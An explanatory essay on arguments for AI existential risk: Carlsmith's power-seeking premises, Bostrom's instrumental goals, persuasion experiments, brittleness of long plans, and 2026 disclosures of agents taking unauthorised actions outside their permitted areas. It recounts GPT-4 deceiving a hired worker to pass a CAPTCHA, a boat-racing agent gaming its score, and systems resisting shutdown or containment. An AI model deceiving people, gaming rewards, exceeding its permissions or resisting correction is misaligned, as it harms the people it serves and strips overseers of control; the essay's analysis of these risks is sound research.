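Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the best-known argument into six premises. By an existential catastrophe he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each premise takes the earlier ones for granted:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
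2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do seek it but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
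6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Understanding matters most in the first premise. "Advanced capability" means outperforming the best people at some of the tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. "Agentic planning" means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world. "Strategic awareness" means that those models represent reasonably accurately the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the world around them.

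A strategically aware system could answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as people can, and would use the answers in its plans. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo plans its moves, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it chose the plan to advance its own objective.

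For Carlsmith's argument to apply, a system has to do something close enough to modelling and planning for people to predict its behaviour on that basis. It doesn't need consciousness, humanlike concepts or any particular algorithm. The argument therefore still holds if systems lack "comprehension" in the sense of inner experience or a human way of thinking, but it is much weaker if they can't predict the results of their actions. For example, a system might learn in training to ask for more computing power whenever a task is hard. If its operators refused, a system with only this habit would keep asking, while one with strategic awareness could work out who else might agree or what reason the operators would accept. Carlsmith briefly considers basing the argument on how trained behaviour might carry over to new situations, but he thinks it is strongest when it assumes planning.

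Planning also affects how large the danger is. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. People have a good chance of noticing and containing a failure like that before it threatens everyone. A system that seeks power would resist containment.

Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65 percent and the whole argument about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in 2022. On his original figures, the other five premises together have a probability of about 8 percent if the first is true (0.05 / 0.65 = 0.077). Lowering the first premise to 10 percent would therefore bring the total below 1 percent if the others stayed the same. But the first premise covers any kind of AI that people could build by 2070, so the weaknesses of today's language models count against it only if later systems share them.

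### Prediction and steering

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) also defines intelligence by what it does, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Bostrom argues that almost any level of this skill could go with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. He also argues that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system whose final goal is to count sand next year has a reason to still be running then, even if it places no value on its own survival.

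Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and an electric motor have little in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. In the same way, they call anything intelligent if it predicts the world and steers it towards some outcome. Stockfish, a chess program, steers the board towards checkmate better than any person, though it works nothing like a human brain.

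Yudkowsky and Soares point out that reality provides a standard for predictions. A tester can score each one by the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what actually happened:

score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Suppose the sky is blue on 80 percent of days. A system that gives blue a probability of 80 percent averages a log score of −0.50. One that says 90 percent averages −0.54, and one that says 100 percent scores minus infinity on the first grey day. The system does best by giving the true probability. Steering toward outcomes has no such common standard, because two equally skilled generals may want opposite results. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares expect more training to make a system's predictions more accurate without making its goals any better.

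An average score can hide poor predictions about rare situations. Suppose a system gives the right outcome a probability of 99 percent in 999 cases out of 1,000, but only 1 percent in the remaining case. Its average score is −0.015, compared with −0.010 for a system that is equally good in every case. Attempts to escape human control would be rare in any training data, so a good average is weak evidence that a system would predict their results well. Vafa and colleagues' orbit model had a broadly similar gap, predicting planets' positions almost perfectly but not the forces on them.

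Bostrom's argument about intermediate goals also depends on such predictions, because a system that can't foresee how a shutdown would affect its goal has no reason to avoid being shut down. He says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the real reasons for preserving itself or gathering resources.

Even a system with excellent foresight might not seek dangerous amounts of power. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that Bostrom's thesis doesn't settle how much power an agent will want. For example, a father needs some power to look after his children, but getting more isn't always in his interests. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) adds that language models learn largely by imitating people, which may give them roughly human goals. Reasoning models could drift from these goals, because developers also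 train them to reach correct answers by whatever steps work.

### Misuse, accidents and reliance

When someone misuses an AI system, that person supplies the goal and probably much of the plan. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the power that very advanced AI would confer, whether people or the AI systems themselves use it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an AI system to help design a virus. The system only needs to give correct technical help, without wanting anything or foreseeing how society will respond.

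Sceptics reply that such a person could find the same information in the scientific literature. Nielsen answers that putting together scattered knowledge is much of what an outstanding scientist does. His argument assumes superhuman systems, so it doesn't show that a system with shallow understanding would be dangerous. But *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, mentions a case in which a fairly weak system gives a very powerful terrorist group the little extra ability it needs. The system can be less accurate if its user is an expert, who can catch mistakes that would defeat a beginner.

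Accidents can happen because a system understands too little. Science News describes how a few small stickers on a stop sign made an AI system read it as "Speed Limit 80". A person who knew what stop signs are for would be unlikely to make that mistake. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a system that learned to play a boat-racing game for points and went in circles because that earned more points than finishing the race. Its designers had wanted it to win, but nothing in its training required it to represent that purpose.

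The harm from such mistakes depends on how much authority people have given the system. Nielsen mentions the 2010 Flash Crash, in which trading algorithms contributed to market losses of more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. He also mentions Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch a nuclear counterattack automatically if the country's leaders were killed. A false reading could lead a system like that to cause a catastrophe, however little it understood.

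People could gradually come to rely on AI that is competent at particular tasks, even if it has no plan to take over. A business might let AI handle its purchasing, then hiring, then investments, because each change saves money. After some years, its employees may no longer know how to do the work themselves. Nielsen doubts that society could simply turn off such systems, and points to social media platforms, which powerful interests now depend on. AI that converses well could speed up this process, since people readily credit fluent programs with intelligence, as they did with Eliza.

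Cappelen and colleagues describe a more dangerous version, in which millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities run large parts of the economy and control weapons. Conflict between people and these systems could become destructive even if no single system were superhuman. Such a conflict requires more understanding than reliance alone does, because each side has to anticipate what the other will do.

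| Argument | What the system must represent | How accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | The results of its actions, and how people will respond to them | Well enough for its plans to survive resistance |
| Conflict between people and many AI systems | What people want and are likely to do | Well enough to choose between cooperation and force |
| Misuse | The technical task that the user gives it | Well enough where the user can't correct it |
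| Accidents | Enough of the task to persuade people to use it | Errors cause the harm |
| Gradual reliance | The ordinary work it takes over | Well enough to seem cheaper or better than people |

The last two arguments hold if the system lacks comprehension, and the misuse argument holds if the system gets the technical details right. Their conclusions also differ in scale. A faulty trading program doesn't try to prevent people from fixing it, so getting from an accident to the loss of humanity's future takes more steps.

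### Small failures and long plans

Sceptics doubt that a system that fails on a slightly altered puzzle could carry out a long plan while people tried to stop it. Mitchell's account of human understanding gives one reason to connect these abilities. On her account, people's concepts let them predict the results of actions even in new situations, which a planner must also be able to do. She also observes that babies form concepts before they learn words, whereas language models start with words and must derive any concepts from them.

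Brookings quotes a 2023 paper in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Jacob Browning write that a system trained only on language will never approximate human intelligence. They recommend that AI systems learn by interacting with the world. Brookings also cites a survey, reported in March 2025, in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

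Simple arithmetic supports the worry about long plans. If each step of a 100-step plan works 95 percent of the time and any failure ruins the plan, the plan will succeed less than 1 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). Even if each step works 99 percent of the time, the plan will succeed only 37 percent of the time. Vafa and colleagues' taxi model often failed in this way when testers added even occasional detours.

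An opponent can make the planner fail more often by seeking out the situations it handles badly. Suppose a system handles 95 out of 100 equally common situations and always fails in the other five. It succeeds 95 percent of the time in ordinary use, but an opponent who discovers those five can make it fail every time. Researchers who test a system on altered problems do a milder version of the same thing.

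But a system that notices its mistakes can do much better. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten failures in the 100-step plan, each step succeeds 99.5 percent of the time after repairs, and the whole plan succeeds 61 percent of the time. Many plans also allow repeated attempts. A scam that works on 2 percent of people has an 87 percent chance of fooling at least one of 100 people, if each case is independent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87). Brittleness therefore protects people best when one failure would end the plan or alert them to it, and gives little protection when a failure has almost no consequences for the plan.

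The evidence that current systems are too brittle to plan has also weakened, most clearly with GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Those games don't adapt to defeat the player, as human opponents would, so they don't test planning against resistance. But critics can no longer infer from GPT-4's failures on shuffled alphabets that language models in general can't learn a new environment.

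Cappelen and colleagues use "technical plateau" for the possibility that scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity, whether through misuse or by acting against people itself. They consider this possibility over the next few thousand years. Evidence that language models can't plan would be relevant to the next few decades, but it wouldn't show that every later design will fail too.

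### Whether doing is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares' chess engine analogy suggests a reply to sceptics. Stockfish can beat a person at chess whether or not it really understands the game. Similarly, if an AI system can get money, copy itself and persuade people to help it, it is just as dangerous whatever anyone calls its inner states.

The reply relies on Mitchell's standard, which defines understanding as reliably doing the right thing in new situations. By that definition, a system cannot lose understanding and keep all its abilities. The chess program Stockfish also plays by fixed rules that its programmers wrote into it. If an opponent could invent a new piece in the middle of a game, Stockfish's strength at ordinary chess would be much less useful. People who want to stop an AI system can similarly change the situation it faces by changing passwords, cutting off power or calling the police.

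The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both are asking about behaviour. Carlsmith asks whether a system behaves as a planner with a world model would, and Mitchell asks whether it behaves reliably in cases it hasn't met. Testing systems in a wider range of situations could therefore settle many of their disagreements. The theorem by Richens and colleagues reduces the disagreement further, because it implies that an agent competent at enough long-term goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions.

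A system's inner workings still matter, even if the word "understanding" doesn't. Testers can't try every situation in advance, so knowing which method a powerful system uses helps a great deal in predicting what it will do in an untested one. Li and Webb's small models solved the same problems equally well, but the ones that had learned a shortcut failed when the tokens swapped roles.

### AI against expert persuaders

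Persuasion is on Carlsmith's list of abilities that bring power, and it seems to require insight into other people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

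The human persuaders had strong incentives, since the best could win up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
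|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see the response it would have generated at any point in their own conversations. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect larger than the AI systems' average.

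In the fourth experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, about three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues found good evidence that much of the AI systems' advantage came from speed and volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The average number of checkable factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness among the groups of humans and AI systems. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares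 only 13 group averages and the researchers didn't vary the number of claims separately from everything else.

These results suggest that an AI system can persuade people without a detailed model of the listener. Many human persuaders said they relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening, but they did no better than those who relied on facts. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A system that can quickly produce many relevant and plausible claims may therefore need to know little about the listener.

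One comparison points the other way. The limited AI system made about 12 checkable claims per conversation. The reported effect of coaching implies that the debaters made between four and five, yet they were just as persuasive. They may have chosen claims that suited the listener better, but their style or the order of their arguments could also explain the result. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test how much the AI systems adapted to each person. A tester could measure this by sometimes giving people replies that the system had written for someone else with a similar opinion. If those replies were almost as persuasive, a model of the individual listener would be adding little to the system's persuasiveness.

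Brookings describes an earlier case that looks more like modeling another person's mind. Researchers told GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out, by hiring a person. Without being told how, the model pretended to have impaired vision, and the worker agreed to help. The excuse worked because it gave the worker an innocent explanation for the request. GPT-4 may have worked this out, or it may have drawn on a familiar association between CAPTCHAs and poor eyesight, but the worker believed the excuse in either case.

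The experiments are weaker evidence on whether a system could escape human control by persuading people. The participants were paid strangers with little at stake, and the conversations were all in text. Among people who took part in a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers detected no lasting effect on donations. A short-lived change of mind could still be enough for a fraud or a single bad decision, but keeping a suspicious security team persuaded for months would be much harder.

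### Unauthorised actions by AI agents

In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that some of their agents had taken unauthorised actions, including some that affected computer systems outside the companies. These incidents show that an agent can cause harm without human-level understanding in every area. They are also evidence of some world modelling, because an agent that acts successfully through a computer network usually has to predict what its commands will do and change course when one fails.

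But they don't show how good the agents' models are. Software gives quick, clear feedback, so an agent can make up for poor predictions by trying many commands. Public text also contains many descriptions of how computer systems work and how people break into them. Disclosures mostly cover attempts that had an effect, so they can't show how often agents' attempts failed.

These incidents do not establish strategic awareness either. An agent may leave its permitted area because it has worked out that doing so will help it, which would be evidence of planning, or by accident, because it has lost track of where the limits are. To distinguish the two, investigators could check the agent's records to see whether it stated the limits correctly before crossing them, took steps to avoid detection, and changed its plans when people responded. Even an agent that did all of these things might understand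 computer networks well without foreseeing what power over people would bring.

### What inflated and understated scores can hide

A score that is too high can lead people to worry about the wrong danger. If a model does well on reasoning tests because the items are familiar, readers may expect it to make long-term plans that it can't make, while a company may trust it with work it can't do reliably. Suppose a company sees that a model scored 95 percent on a public test and uses it for 10,000 decisions, expecting about 500 mistakes. If the model is right on only 80 percent of the company's own cases, it will make about 2,000 mistakes, and the company may have assigned too few people to catch them.

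Shortcuts can also make many systems fail in the same way. Two human clerks may misread different forms, but copies of one model are likely to misread the same form in the same way. If hundreds of companies use that model, one unusual kind of case could cause the same mistake in all of them. An average score doesn't measure this risk, because shared errors lower it no more than scattered ones.

A score can also understate what a system can do. If Hackenburg and colleagues had tested only the AI system limited to human speed, they would have concluded that AI was about as persuasive as coached debaters. Astra's score on the Standard harness would likewise have understated what it could do with its earlier reasoning available. Someone who wants to misuse a system has good reason to give it the memory, tools and extra attempts that a tester left out.

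Testers should choose conditions that fit the decision their results will inform. To judge whether a system is too dangerous to release, they need to know the best it can do with skilled help. A hospital that wants to rely on the same system needs to know how it performs when the hospital's own staff use it on their own patients, including unusual cases.

Underestimating AI ability can also make people think they have more time than they do. In July 2025, Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to make advanced systems safe. Such judgements can be right when they are made and still go out of date quickly, as the jump in OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 scores from Sol to Astra suggests.
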